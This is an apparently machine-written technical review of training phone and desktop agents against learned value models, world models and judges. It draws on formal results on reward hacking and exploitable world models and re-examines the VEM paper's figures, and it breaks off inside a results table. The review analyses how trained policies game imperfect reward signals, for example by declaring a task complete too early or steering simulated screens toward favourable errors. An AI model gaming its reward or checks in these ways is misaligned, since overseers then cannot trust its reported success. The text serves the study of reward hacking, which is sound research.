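# Learned value models as stand-in environments for training computer-use agents, and how policies exploit them

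## Why agents are trained against a learned stand-in for the computer

A computer-use agent, or graphical user interface (GUI) agent, is a model that reads screenshots or page text and acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which handles images and text, and many then improve it by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the better-scored behaviour more likely. Training on a real phone, browser or desktop can be slow and sometimes dangerous, and a real device seldom indicates whether a task succeeded. Some researchers therefore use a learned model to supply the training signal instead of the real device or website. Any such model has errors, and an algorithm that searches for highly scored behaviour will also find some of them.

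### One phone task as a decision process

The Android-in-the-Wild dataset contains shopping tasks like "Go to newegg.com, search for razer kraken, and select the first entry". It has about 715,000 recorded episodes of phone use, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent on such tasks in Android emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on a server. It treated each task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step under uncertainty.

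The state is the information the agent has when it acts, here the last two screenshots and the instruction. An action is a tap or slide at some coordinates, a typed string, a press of HOME, BACK or ENTER, or a decision to finish. The transition function gives the probability of each next state. For example, after a tap on the search button, the results page usually loads, but a pop-up advertisement may appear. The reward is 1 at the end if the agent has done what the instruction asked and 0 otherwise. A shopping episode lasts at most 20 steps. Hu and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, the process is only partially observable, because a screenshot leaves out application memory, files, databases and network state.

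A policy, written π(a | s), is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.95, finishing the Newegg task on the sixth action gives a return of 0.77, and finishing on the twelfth gives 0.57. Bai and colleagues used no discount (γ = 1), so both episodes give a return of 1 and the expected return is the success rate.

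The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. If the first result on a search page leads to the right product page, and the policy finishes correctly from there nine times in ten, then tapping that result has a Q-value of 0.9. Tapping an advertisement might be worth 0.4 if the policy often finds its way back, and close to 0 if it never does. The same tap on the same screen can therefore have different values under different policies, which matters whenever a Q-function estimated from one policy's behaviour is used to train another.

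Such estimates often come from offline data, a fixed log of past episodes. The policy that produced the log, human or machine, is the behaviour policy. For one offline experiment, Bai and colleagues collected 1,296 shopping episodes using an earlier agent, trained on human demonstrations, as the behaviour policy. A log's coverage is the set of state-action pairs it represents well enough to learn from. If the behaviour policy almost never chose to finish on a results page, the log has almost no data on what happens then, and a network's estimate for that pair is a guess extrapolated from other screens.

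The bad guesses are likely to have an effect out of proportion to their number. Q-learning, a common way of fitting the Q-function, updates an estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions in the next state, including ones that nobody logged. Some of the unlogged actions will have estimates that are too high by chance, and the maximum picks those. Hu and colleagues describe this as the basic difficulty of learning from offline data. The distribution shift between the logged states and those the new policy reaches makes it worse over long episodes.

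### What live training costs

Authors most often cite slowness as the drawback of training on a real computer. Hu and colleagues put a single step in a live interface at 0.5 to 2 seconds because of network delay and page rendering. On the desktop, *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports that a complete rollout (one episode from reset to finish) takes about 5 minutes and that about 10,000 are needed, which would take about 35 days if run one after another. Teams can mostly overcome this by spending on hardware and engineering to run many environments in parallel. In *CUA-Universe*, each virtual machine needed only four virtual processors and no graphics card, so the team could run many at once and finish the whole collection in 1.3 to 1.5 days on one 128-core server. *MintAct* (2026) reports running more than 100 Android emulators at once during live reinforcement learning.

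Training on real websites causes problems that more hardware does not solve. Bai and colleagues trained a policy on data from 1 to 3 June and then froze it. Its success rate on shopping tasks fell between 7 and 11 June as sites and apps changed, while a copy that kept training on new episodes maintained its success rate. They excluded Amazon and all add-to-cart tasks because those often triggered CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to block automated visitors. They also excluded tasks that needed a Google account, since parallel logins can raise security flags. Some of the remaining sites temporarily blocked the agent for visiting too often.

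Some actions also can't be undone, such as making a purchase, sending an email or deleting a file. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024) left out app-installation tasks because they required credit card details. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) gives safety and privacy as reasons to use learned simulators even where interaction is fast, because a half-trained policy should not operate a live account with money in it.

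The last difficulty is producing the reward. A mathematics problem comes with an answer to compare against, but for a computer task someone has to prepare a starting state and write a program that checks the final one. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes hours of expert work per task. It instead uses coding agents to write the tasks, starting states and checkers, and to build 94 mock web applications that a trainer can reset. This produced 32,112 checkable tasks across 110 environments. The mocks are ordinary programs, so training in them requires neither live accounts nor learned predictions, but the agent still practises on imitations of the sites.

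Established benchmarks also include checkers. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks with randomised details on an emulated Android phone and determines success from the phone's state, according to *AppVLM* (2025). WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of shopping, forum, code-hosting and content-management sites, and checks the state of the site after the agent finishes. OSWorld has 369 tasks in real desktop applications and operating systems, and each task has its own program for checking the outcome.

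### Cheaper real environments

The case for a stand-in depends on how efficiently the real software can be run. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, September 2026) lets parallel episodes share running application processes, instead of following the usual practice of giving each episode a complete copy of the software. Only the changeable state is private to each episode. For example, two agents can shop on the same web server while each has its own database branch, session, cache and browser profile. To reset an episode, the system swaps in a clean private state without restarting the server.

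With eight environments running at a time, throughput was 2.22 times that of conventional Docker containers on WebArena and 3.08 times on OSWorld. The paper's headline figure of 6.20 comes from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of image-heavy web tasks, and is less certain, because the measurements in the paper's appendix give about 4.3 for the same comparison. Memory per WebArena environment fell from 2,103 to 464 MiB. Agents learned about as much in the shared system as in Docker. Reinforcement learning raised a small model's OSWorld score by 3.88 percentage points in the shared system and 3.87 in Docker, and its WebArena score by 2.95 and 3.08.

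These results weaken the argument from speed, though by less than the multiples suggest, because much of the saving is in set-up. In the Docker runs, preparation took 68.85 seconds of a 69.20-second batch on WebArena and 20.75 seconds of a 27.48-second batch on OSWorld. The saving would be a much smaller share of a five-minute desktop episode like those *CUA-Universe* describes. The lower memory use might matter more, since it should let one server hold more environments, but Yan and colleagues did not measure how many.

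They also tested no phones, and they relied on software that a laboratory can host and on benchmarks that already have checkers. Commercial sites that block bots are still hard to train on, and so are tasks whose success no program can verify. Yan and colleagues also object that learned simulators omit hidden state and real side effects. Yang, who argues for such simulators, concedes that a simulated shop only approximates its payment system, so an agent may struggle when it moves to the live one. The case for a stand-in looks strongest where a large log already exists and live practice is unsafe or impossible to score, and it is now fairly weak for self-hosted software with a working checker.

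### What the learned model replaces

In place of the real computer, a learned model can estimate the value of an action, predict the next screen, or classify an attempt as a success or failure. Designs often combine these roles, but each lets the policy exploit the model's errors in a different way.

A value model takes a screen, an instruction and a proposed action, and directly estimates something like Q, a score for how far the action should advance the task. The Value Environment Model (VEM), which a Microsoft team published in 2025, is a frozen value model that provided the only reward for training its policy. When the screens come from a log, the policy controls only the action it proposes on each one. It cannot choose the screens, observe what its action would have led to, or change the value model's weights. A mistake on one screen therefore cannot affect the next during training.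 At deployment, the policy's actions determine which screens come up, and some may be very different from those in the log.

A world model predicts the next screen or page state from the current one and an action. Its appeal is that the policy cannot affect a real server. But the policy has much more influence here, because each action shapes the predicted screen that becomes the input to the next prediction. Over many steps, it can steer towards states where prediction errors favour it, such as a checkout page that always leads to a confirmation. Yang warns, in discussing simulated customers, that agents may exploit artifacts of the simulator. A world model also leaves open how reward is assigned, so Yang treats the model of dynamics and the model of reward as separate parts.

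A judge decides from screenshots or logs whether the task was completed. The policy may act on a real or emulated device, so the screens and the effects of its actions are real. The policy can influence the judge's evidence through where the episode ends, what is visible there, and any text it writes that the judge reads. It cannot change how the device behaves, or change the judge unless the developers retrain the judge on its episodes. Bai and colleagues used the Gemini 1.5 Pro model as their judge and found that its success rates were within 3 percentage points of human ratings for almost all agents. Similar overall rates can hide errors on individual episodes, since wrongly passed and wrongly failed episodes can cancel out.

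In *MobileRL* (2025), the training tasks from AndroidLab, another phone benchmark, had no rule-based reward, so the team trained a judge that was right on 86% of 1,000 verified episodes. The training curve was less smooth than on AndroidWorld, where rules supplied the reward. The team attributes this to the judge, though the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the judge's errors are random or systematic. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a policy can learn to produce errors that recur whenever an episode ends on a certain kind of page.

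### What counts as exploitation

Return to the Newegg results page, and suppose the policy chooses between tapping the first result and declaring the task complete. In the real environment the tap leads to success 80% of the time. The declaration always fails, because the agent has not selected anything yet. Now suppose that a value model has learned from a log in which declarations came almost entirely at the end of successful episodes, often on pages that looked much like this one. It scores the tap at 0.70 and the declaration at 0.75. (The numbers are invented.)

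A policy that taps 90% of the time and declares 10% of the time has an expected score from the value model (the proxy return) of 0.705 on this screen and a true success rate (the true return) of 72%. Training against the value model makes the policy declare more often, because declaring has the higher score. Once the policy declares 95% of the time, the proxy return has risen to about 0.75 and the true return has fallen to 4%.

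Exploitation is a gain in proxy return that comes from the stand-in's errors and leaves true return unchanged or lower. The policy need not intend this or be aware that a model is scoring it. The theoretical literature has formal definitions of the related idea of reward hacking, but the definition above is enough to sort the cases.

The value model has ordinary errors before any policy trains on it. In the example, it underrates the tap by 0.10 and overrates the declaration by 0.75, and neither error does harm until optimisation moves the policy towards it. Underrating may lead the policy to miss a good action, but it gives the policy nothing to exploit.

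Overfitting is a failure to generalise to new cases. A policy might memorise where Newegg puts its search box, succeed on every training task on the real site, and then fail at another shop. A policy that exploits a value model by declaring completion too soon fails even on the tasks it trained on. Overfitting in the value model can also lead to exploitation, because a model that has overfitted its log is likely to contain errors that a policy can use.

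Tampering means that the agent changes the grader or its records, for example by editing the checking script or overwriting the score file. The agent can't do this when the grader is a frozen value model on a separate server, because it has no access to the model or its records. The premature declaration changes no weights or files, and the agent has only chosen an action that the model overrates.

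Quitting early does not by itself show which of these has happened. Bai and colleagues used it as one of the categories for classifying the mistakes of every agent they compared, including agents that were only prompted and never trained against a learned score. To show exploitation, researchers need to measure both the stand-in's score and success on the real device over the course of training, and show that the gap between them comes from actions the stand-in overrates.

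## Theory: when optimising an imperfect signal selects worse behaviour

### Selection on noise

Picking the action with the highest score favours overrated actions, even when the score has no overall bias. Suppose that N actions on a screen are equally good, and that a value model's score for each is the true value plus an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation s. On average, the highest score exceeds the true value by about 0.56s for N = 2, 1.03s for N = 4, 1.77s for N = 16 and 2.34s for N = 64. The overestimate grows with N because each extra action is another chance of a large positive error, but the growth gradually slows.

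The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this maximisation bias, or the optimizer's curse, and gives an example. An agent can end the episode with a reward of 0, or move to a state with many actions whose rewards have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Moving on is the worse choice, but if the agent has tried ten of those actions once each, the highest reward it has seen will be about 1.4 on average, so it will probably move on. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) relates the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

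Policy-gradient training has an effect similar to that of best-of-N training, which lists N candidates and takes the best. Policy-gradient training samples actions and makes the highly scored ones more likely, and over thousands of updates it compares a great many actions.

An overestimate doesn't by itself make the chosen action worse. If all the actions are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is chosen. If their true values also vary, with an independent Gaussian spread of standard deviation v, then a share v²/(v² + s²) of the highest-scoring action's apparent advantage is real, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. With v = s, half of the advantage is real, and searching more candidates raises both the chosen action's true value and the overestimate. Independent noise of this kind makes the proxy return too optimistic without making further optimisation harmful.

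Searching over more candidates can select a worse action when most of the extra candidates are bad. Suppose one action has a true value of 0.8, all the others have 0.5, and s = 0.2. With 4 candidates, the good action gets the top score about 70% of the time, and the selected action has an average score of 0.85 and an average true value of 0.71. With 16 candidates, the good action gets the top score only 42% of the time. The selected action's average score rises to 0.92, while its average true value falls to 0.63. Phone control probably resembles this example more than the previous one, since a tap can land anywhere on the screen and most places are wrong.

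### Shared and systematic errors

Selection adds less overestimation when the errors are positively correlated. If a value model overrates every action on a screen by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and selection adds no further overestimation. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, selection adds √(1 − ρ) times as much overestimation as it would with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

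A systematic error is more dangerous because it affects a recognisable kind of action, such as declaring a task complete on a results page in the earlier example, and recurs wherever that action is available. Choosing the action with one model and estimating its value with another, as in cross-validation, partly corrects for independent errors, though van Hasselt found that the accuracy of cross-validation depends heavily on the problem. Two value models trained on the same log are likely to share a systematic error, so the second estimate would not reveal the mistake.

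Freezing the value model also makes its random errors persistent. *VEM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts it as an advantage that a frozen model always gives the same score to the same screen and action. This makes training steadier, but an error never averages out, and the policy has all of training to learn it.

Good accuracy on held-out data does not rule this out. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case, outside reinforcement learning, in which a decision-maker picks the treatment with the best predicted outcome. The model is accurate and calibrated, the historical treatments were random, and the decision-maker uses separate data for choosing and evaluating (sample splitting). Yet the chosen treatment has no benefit, so the predicted benefit is entirely error, and the construction can make that error arbitrarily large. This happens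 because the model's functional form can't match the true curve, and optimisation moves the decision to where the mismatch is worst.

The Newegg example works the same way. Suppose one in a thousand logged actions on the results page declared the task complete. The value model overrates that action by 0.75, but this adds less than 0.001 to its average error on the log, which is about 0.10 because it underrates the tap. Once the policy declares completion 95% of the time, the unchanged value model has an average error of about 0.72 on the policy's actions.

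In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) describe an error-regret mismatch, in which a reward model has low error on its data distribution but optimising it can still produce a policy with high regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return. They prove that, for a given data distribution, a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret. But for any error level fixed in advance, some data distributions allow a policy with high regret. A value model's accuracy on its log is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will behave after training against it.

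### Hackable rewards

A policy can gain in proxy return and lose in true return only if the two signals rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built their definition on this. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of policy π under the reward functions R₁ and R₂. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

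J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. One may still treat two policies as equal where the other prefers one of them, so an unhackable proxy can be cruder than the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom at 1 each and the kitchen at 0 is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy can also be hackable if it ignores how much more some rooms are worth than others. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards each at 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic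 and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

Their main theorem shows that safe proxies are rare on any policy set that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set has at least one policy whose action probabilities can all be changed slightly, in any direction, to give another policy in the set. The set of all stochastic policies is one example. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. On finite sets, by contrast, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists.

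Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict. It counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change, even though training on the proxy would never produce it. They also warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In an earlier experiment they cite, hacking occurred in five of nine settings with hand-made proxies.

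*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to something a developer could test. It considers what happens when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, but optimisation breaks the correlation. In the formal statement given by *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a computer-use agent, the natural reference is the agent before training. A developer can compare the success rates of the agent before and after training on the real device, though the trained agent may not be the policy that maximises the proxy, which is the one the definition concerns.

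### Exploitable world models

The definition of hackability holds the environment fixed and varies the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes the reward and varies the transition function instead. Two transition functions T and T′ are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Here J_T(π) is the return of π when the screens follow T.

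Errors in a world model's predicted transitions can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the reward is correct. In an invented example, an online shop requires an address before payment. One policy fills in the address and then pays, and another pays at once. On the real site they succeed 80% and 10% of the time. The world model has learned mostly from completed purchases, so it predicts a confirmation page after almost every press of the pay button. In its rollouts the careful policy succeeds 85% of the time and the hasty one 95%, because the careful policy has more steps at which something can go wrong. The reward is correct in both cases, since a confirmed order is the goal, but the model wrongly predicts when an order will be confirmed.

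The paper calls any such reversal a value inversion, whether it comes from the reward or the transitions. It proves that inversions are unavoidable on large policy sets. The proof for rewards doesn't carry over directly to transitions, because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. But return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so it is smooth, and one can work out which small changes to a given policy would raise it.

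Two of those probabilities might be p, for using the search box, and q, for tapping the first result. If the real success rate rises by 0.3 per unit of p and 0.1 per unit of q, and the predicted rate rises by 0.1 per unit of p and 0.3 per unit of q, then raising either probability raises both rates. But raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by 0.01 raises the real rate by 0.002 and lowers the predicted rate by 0.002. The policies before and after this change form an inverted pair.

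The same construction works wherever the two gradients (the directions of steepest increase) are not parallel, and also where they point in opposite directions. It fails only if the gradients point the same way throughout the region. Because the returns are ratios of polynomials, that agreement then extends to every policy, so the two transition functions rank all policies identically. The paper's Theorem 1 therefore states that a policy set contains an inversion if it contains an open subset, neither value function is constant, and the two do not rank all policies identically. The result still holds when the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies, or to nearly deterministic ones.

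The inversions may be as small as the one in the example. A neural network also can't adjust its behaviour on every screen independently, so the policies it can represent probably don't contain the open set that the theorem requires. Even so, if the gradients with respect to the network's weights point in different directions at some setting of the weights, a small step from there produces an inverted pair.

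The paper finds that the existence of unhackable proxies for finite policy sets has no counterpart for transition functions. Its counterexample is a task with three policies in which no pair of transition functions ranks the policies differently and is also unexploitable. But every transition function in that task ranks the policies the same way, so no exploitation can occur there.

The paper also shows that every case of exploitation corresponds to a case of hacking. If a faulty world model ranks two policies wrongly, a wrong reward in the real environment can reproduce the mistaken ranking. This reward is defined for each action in each state as how often the worse policy takes that action there in the real environment, minus how often the truly better policy does, with later visits discounted. Under this reward, the worse policy beats the better one by the sum of the squared differences,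 which is always positive.

A faulty score can reverse rankings of policies that no faulty transition function could reverse. Suppose the true reward gives 1 for each press of one button and the proxy gives 1 for each press of another, whatever the screen. A policy that presses only the first button earns more true reward than one that presses only the second, but less proxy reward, so the rewards are hackable. Errors in predicting the next screen can't change either policy's return, because neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the screen. This doesn't make world models safer, because training a policy in one also requires a reward.

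### The safe horizon

Small inversions are unavoidable, and how large they can get depends on how quickly transition errors accumulate. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) works out this rate exactly.

The world model's one-step error, d, is the largest total variation distance between its next-state distribution and the real environment's, over all states and actions. This is the largest share of probability that the model can misplace in one step. If the model and the real environment start in the same state and follow the same policy, their state distributions agree on at least 1 − d of the probability after one step and at least (1 − d)ᵗ after t steps. The older version of the lemma added a new error of d at every step, so the total misplaced probability could exceed 1. With γ = 0.99, d = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no return can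 exceed 100, but the older version bounds the error in return at 495, compared with 83 for Lobel and Parr's bound.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds on this with a tolerance e. Two transition functions are e-exploitable if some pair of policies is inverted by more than e in both directions. If the predicted and real returns of every policy differ by at most B, such an inversion requires B to exceed e. Setting B equal to e and solving for the horizon gives

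H = [(1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)] / 2.

H is the longest effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), at which the guarantee holds. The reward at each step must lie between 0 and 1. When e = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√d.

An effective horizon isn't quite the same as a number of steps, and it is infinite when training uses no discount, as in Bai and colleagues' work. Lobel and Parr also give a version of their bound for episodes of fixed length, and the third column below applies the same e = 1 test to that version. The last two columns use the overlap (1 − d)ᵗ to bound the gap between predicted and real success rates on a task that gives one reward at the end, for success or failure.

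| Worst-case error d | H for e = 1 | Longest fixed episode for e = 1 | Largest success gap, 10 steps | Largest success gap, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 7 steps | 40 points | 92 points |
| 0.01 | 11 | 14 steps | 10 points | 39 points |
| 0.001 | 33 | 45 steps | 1 point | 5 points |

Computer tasks often take 10 to 50 steps. Zheng and colleagues trained an agent that averaged 7.83 steps on phone tasks, and Bai and colleagues capped shopping episodes at 20. At d = 0.05, neither version of the guarantee covers a ten-step task. At d = 0.01, both cover ten steps but neither covers twenty. Even at d = 0.001, neither covers fifty.

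Setting e = 1 suits tasks that give a reward at every step. If an episode gives only a final reward of at most 1, no two policies can differ by more than 1, so a guarantee against larger inversions rules nothing out. For such tasks, the gap between predicted and real success rates is more informative. With d = 0.01 and ten steps, this gap is at most about 10 points for any policy. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy for a wrong model, when run in the real environment, falls short of the best possible policy by at most twice the largest such gap, or about 19 points here.

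### What the guarantees leave out

These figures look manageable only when d is small, and d is the worst error over every state and action, including ones the policy may never meet. If a world model is completely wrong about a single pop-up, d is 1 and H falls to 2 for e = 1. Under a literal reading of d, even a wrong clock in the corner of a predicted screenshot counts as a complete error, because the predicted image never matches the real one. A usable d for screens would have to treat images as the same state when they differ only in irrelevant details, and someone would have to decide which details those are.

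In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) bound the gap between predicted and real return using a world model's average error on its training data, plus a penalty for how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. The penalty makes the bound very loose. With γ = 0.9, an average error of 0.01 and a policy shift of 0.05, the bound allows a gap of 21.8, when the largest possible return is 10. For rollouts that branch off from real states, their first bound is smallest at a length of zero, which means not using the world model at all. They then measured how error grew as the policy moved away from the data, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. Their analysis justified short predicted rollouts only when it used that measured growth rate.

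Staying below the safe horizon H is sufficient to rule out inversions larger than e, but exceeding H does not mean they will occur. The paper shows that its bound is tight by constructing a case that reaches it exactly, in which the world model swaps the effects of two actions. A typical world model has errors that don't fit this pattern so neatly, and a policy may do well in it at horizons far beyond H.

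Training will not necessarily find an inverted pair, even if one exists. When Janner and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot with short predicted rollouts, the policy's returns in the world model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across their tasks the world model tended to underestimate real returns. Predictions remained accurate enough over 200 steps, but training on them worked worse than training on shorter rollouts, and at 500 steps the errors were too large for effective learning. These results are evidence that exploitation can be avoided, but Janner and colleagues used several world models together and kept correcting them by retraining on fresh data from the real environment, which does not happen with a frozen world model.

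The proofs also assume finite sets of states and actions. This is less of a problem for computer use, because a screenshot has finitely many possible pixel values and a typed string has a maximum length. The assumption that the agent sees the full state is harder to meet, because a screenshot doesn't show all of it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves partially observed environments to future work.

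### Score errors and transition errors

The paper mentions one exception to its results in passing, and it bears directly on value models. If γ = 0, only the first action counts, and the return is

J(π) = Σₛ d₀(s) Σₐ π(a | s) R(s, a),

where d₀ is the distribution of starting states. The transition function doesn't appear, so all transition functions rank policies identically and none is exploitable.

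VEM's training objective has this form, with the logged screens in place of d₀ and the frozen value model's score Q(s, a) in place of R. The policy therefore has no transition errors to exploit during training, only errors in the score.

A value model still encodes assumptions about what happens next. It may overrate the pay button, for example, because it has learned that confirmation usually follows. But the policy can exploit this mistake only one action at a time.

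At deployment, losses add up across steps. If the score is within η of the best achievable Q-value for every action on every screen the policy meets, a policy that takes the highest-scoring action loses at most 2η per step, or 2ηT over T steps. With η = 0.02 and ten steps, the success rate could fall by up to 40 percentage points. For a world model with worst-case transition error d and a correct final reward, the loss is at most 2dT, which grows with length in the same way. The theory therefore gives no general reason to prefer value models. The value-model bound also assumes accuracy on screens and actions outside the log, where errors are likely to be largest. The performance bound that Zheng and colleagues give for VEM avoids this assumption only by requiring the policy to keep to logged actions.

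A predicted rollout usually combines transition errors with scoring errors, because a judge still has to score the final screen. With d = 0.01 and 20 steps, transition errors alone allow a gap of up to 18 points between predicted and real success. If the judge can also be wrong by up to 0.05 on any final screen, the limit rises to 22 points. The gap could be larger still, because the policy can steer towards predicted screens unlike those the developers used to test the judge, where its error may exceed 0.05. The branched rollouts of Janner and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from real states and predicting only a few steps.

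These differences lead to testable predictions. A policy that exploits a value model trained on logged screens should favour particular actions that the model overrates, such as stopping too early, and better coverage of those actions in the logs should reduce the exploitation. In a world model, exploitation should also grow with the length of the predicted rollout, even if the reward is correct.

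## Training experiments with a frozen value model

Zheng and colleagues trained a phone agent on logged screens from Android-in-the-Wild, using the score from their value model, VEM, as the only reward. In a small test on live Android devices, the trained agent completed more tasks than the agent they had started from. VEM rated many bad actions as good, and the published results don't show whether the policy exploited these errors.

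### From logged episodes to a reward

The episodes come from two parts of the dataset, General and Webshopping. General tasks are mostly look-ups such as "what's on the menu at Red Lobster?", and Webshopping tasks involve finding products on shop sites. The training data had 436 General episodes (3,340 steps) and 560 Webshopping episodes (6,240 steps).

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a vision-language model, labelled every step. It received the instruction, all the actions and screenshots from the episode, and the step to rate. It rated the step 2 if the action was the best choice at that point and 1 if it was not, and the training objective treats these ratings as 1 and 0. The prompt's examples of bad actions include typing the wrong text, tapping something that may open an advertisement and announcing success too early. Its examples of good actions include choosing the right entry point and pressing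 HOME to leave an unrelated page. Labelling took about three hours, and Zheng and colleagues report that the labels were 90% consistent with human judgement.

They then fitted a value model to these labels, starting from Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model. It receives the instruction, a text list of the earlier actions, the current screenshot and the proposed action, with a red dot to mark any tap. It doesn't receive the rest of the episode, which GPT-4o had. Training minimises the squared error

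E[(Q(s, a) − ℓ(s, a))²], with s and a both from the log,

where ℓ is the label. The score that minimises this is the probability that GPT-4o would label the action good, given what the value model can see. After this stage Zheng and colleagues froze the model.

The policy was Auto-GUI, a small agent that had already learned from human demonstrations. In each round of training it received a logged screen and proposed an action, and the frozen model scored the proposal. A variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy, then made the better-scored actions more likely. The policy therefore maximises

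E[Q(s, a)], with s from the log and a from the policy.

The action comes from the log in one expectation and from the policy in the other. Suppose the log has a tap on the first result of the Newegg page, and GPT-4o labelled that tap good. During training, the policy might instead propose tapping the second result, scrolling or pressing BACK. GPT-4o never labelled those actions on that screen, so the value model has to extrapolate to score them.

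Each logged screen has only one labelled action, so the value model seldom has to distinguish a good action from a bad one on the same screen. It could fit many of the labels from context alone. After several mistakes, for example, the next action may be likely to have a bad label whatever it is. A score that depended mostly on the screen would be useless for training, because it would rate all of the policy's options about the same. The held-out test can't easily detect this problem, because its screens also have only one labelled action each.

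Some mistakes are probably rare in the log. Human taps usually land on a button or a link, so few should fall in the gap between two links. If every logged episode ends with a declaration that the task is complete, these declarations make up about 13% of the General steps and 9% of the shopping steps, and almost all of them occur on final screens. GPT-4o's instructions treat a premature declaration as bad, but the value model can learn this only from the premature declarations in the log.

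### How often the value model is wrong

Zheng and colleagues tested the value model on 777 General steps, of which GPT-4o had labelled 563 good and 214 bad, and on 772 shopping steps, with 499 good and 273 bad. They report precision (the share of steps scored good that had a good label) and recall (the share of good-labelled steps that the model scored good). Together with the label counts, these figures are enough to calculate how many bad steps the model scored good, which is what matters for exploitation.

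On General tasks, the model's recall was 0.78, so it scored about 439 of the 563 good steps as good. Its precision was 0.81, so it scored about 542 steps as good in total, of which about 103 were bad. Precision and recall were similar on shopping tasks, at 0.82 and 0.79.

| | General | Webshopping |
|---|---|---|
| Good steps scored good | 439 of 563 (78%) | 394 of 499 (79%) |
| Bad steps scored good | 103 of 214 (48%) | 87 of 273 (32%) |
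| Reported accuracy | 71% | 75% |
| Accuracy from calling every step good | 72.5% | 64.6% |

Because the published figures are rounded, the counts of bad steps could be off by about four in either direction. The implied accuracies, 70.8% and 75.2%, agree with the reported ones. The paper's text gives an accuracy of 69% for the two datasets, which is lower than both accuracies in its table.

On General tasks, the value model scored almost half of the bad steps as good and was slightly less accurate than labeling every step good. On shopping tasks, it was about ten percentage points more accurate than that baseline. All of these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels. If "90% consistent" means that GPT-4o's labels matched people's 90% of the time, the value model's labels matched people's on between 61% and 81% of the General steps, or about 67% if its errors are unrelated to GPT-4o's.

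Zheng and colleagues consider this accurate enough to train a policy. Their view has some merit because VEM separates good actions from bad ones on average, which gives the policy something to learn from, unlike a rule that calls every action good. On General tasks, a good action has a 78% chance of a good score and a bad one has a 48% chance. That difference of 30 percentage points rises to 47 on shopping tasks.

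But a frozen model repeats its errors, so the number of overrated actions on each screen matters too. Suppose a screen has one good action and three bad ones, and errors occur independently at the rates in the table. A policy that picks at random among the actions scored good (or among all four if none is) would choose the good action about 38% of the time on General tasks and about 50% on shopping tasks, compared with 25% if it ignored the scores. The reward is informative in both cases, but a policy that fully optimized for it would often settle on a bad action. The error rates in the table also come from logged actions, and they could be higher for the unlogged actions that training rewards.

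### Results on logged screens and live phones

Zheng and colleagues evaluated the agents offline by comparing each agent's proposed actions with the ones human demonstrators had recorded. They also tested the agents online, giving them up to ten steps to complete tasks on live Android devices, and GPT-4o judged whether they had succeeded.

The baselines included GPT-4o itself, without task-specific training, and Auto-GUI before any reinforcement learning. CogAgent and SeeClick are other agents trained on demonstrations. DigiRL, the agent from Bai and colleagues, has two versions, one trained only on logged data and one that also practised on live emulators. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, as reported in the 2025 version of the VEM paper.

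| Agent | General, offline | General, online | Shopping, offline | Shopping, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Auto-GUI | 20.0 | 28.81 | 18.0 | 2.86 |
| CogAgent | 16.0 | 38.98 | 9.0 | 14.29 |
| SeeClick | 26.0 | 25.42 | 18.0 | 11.43 |
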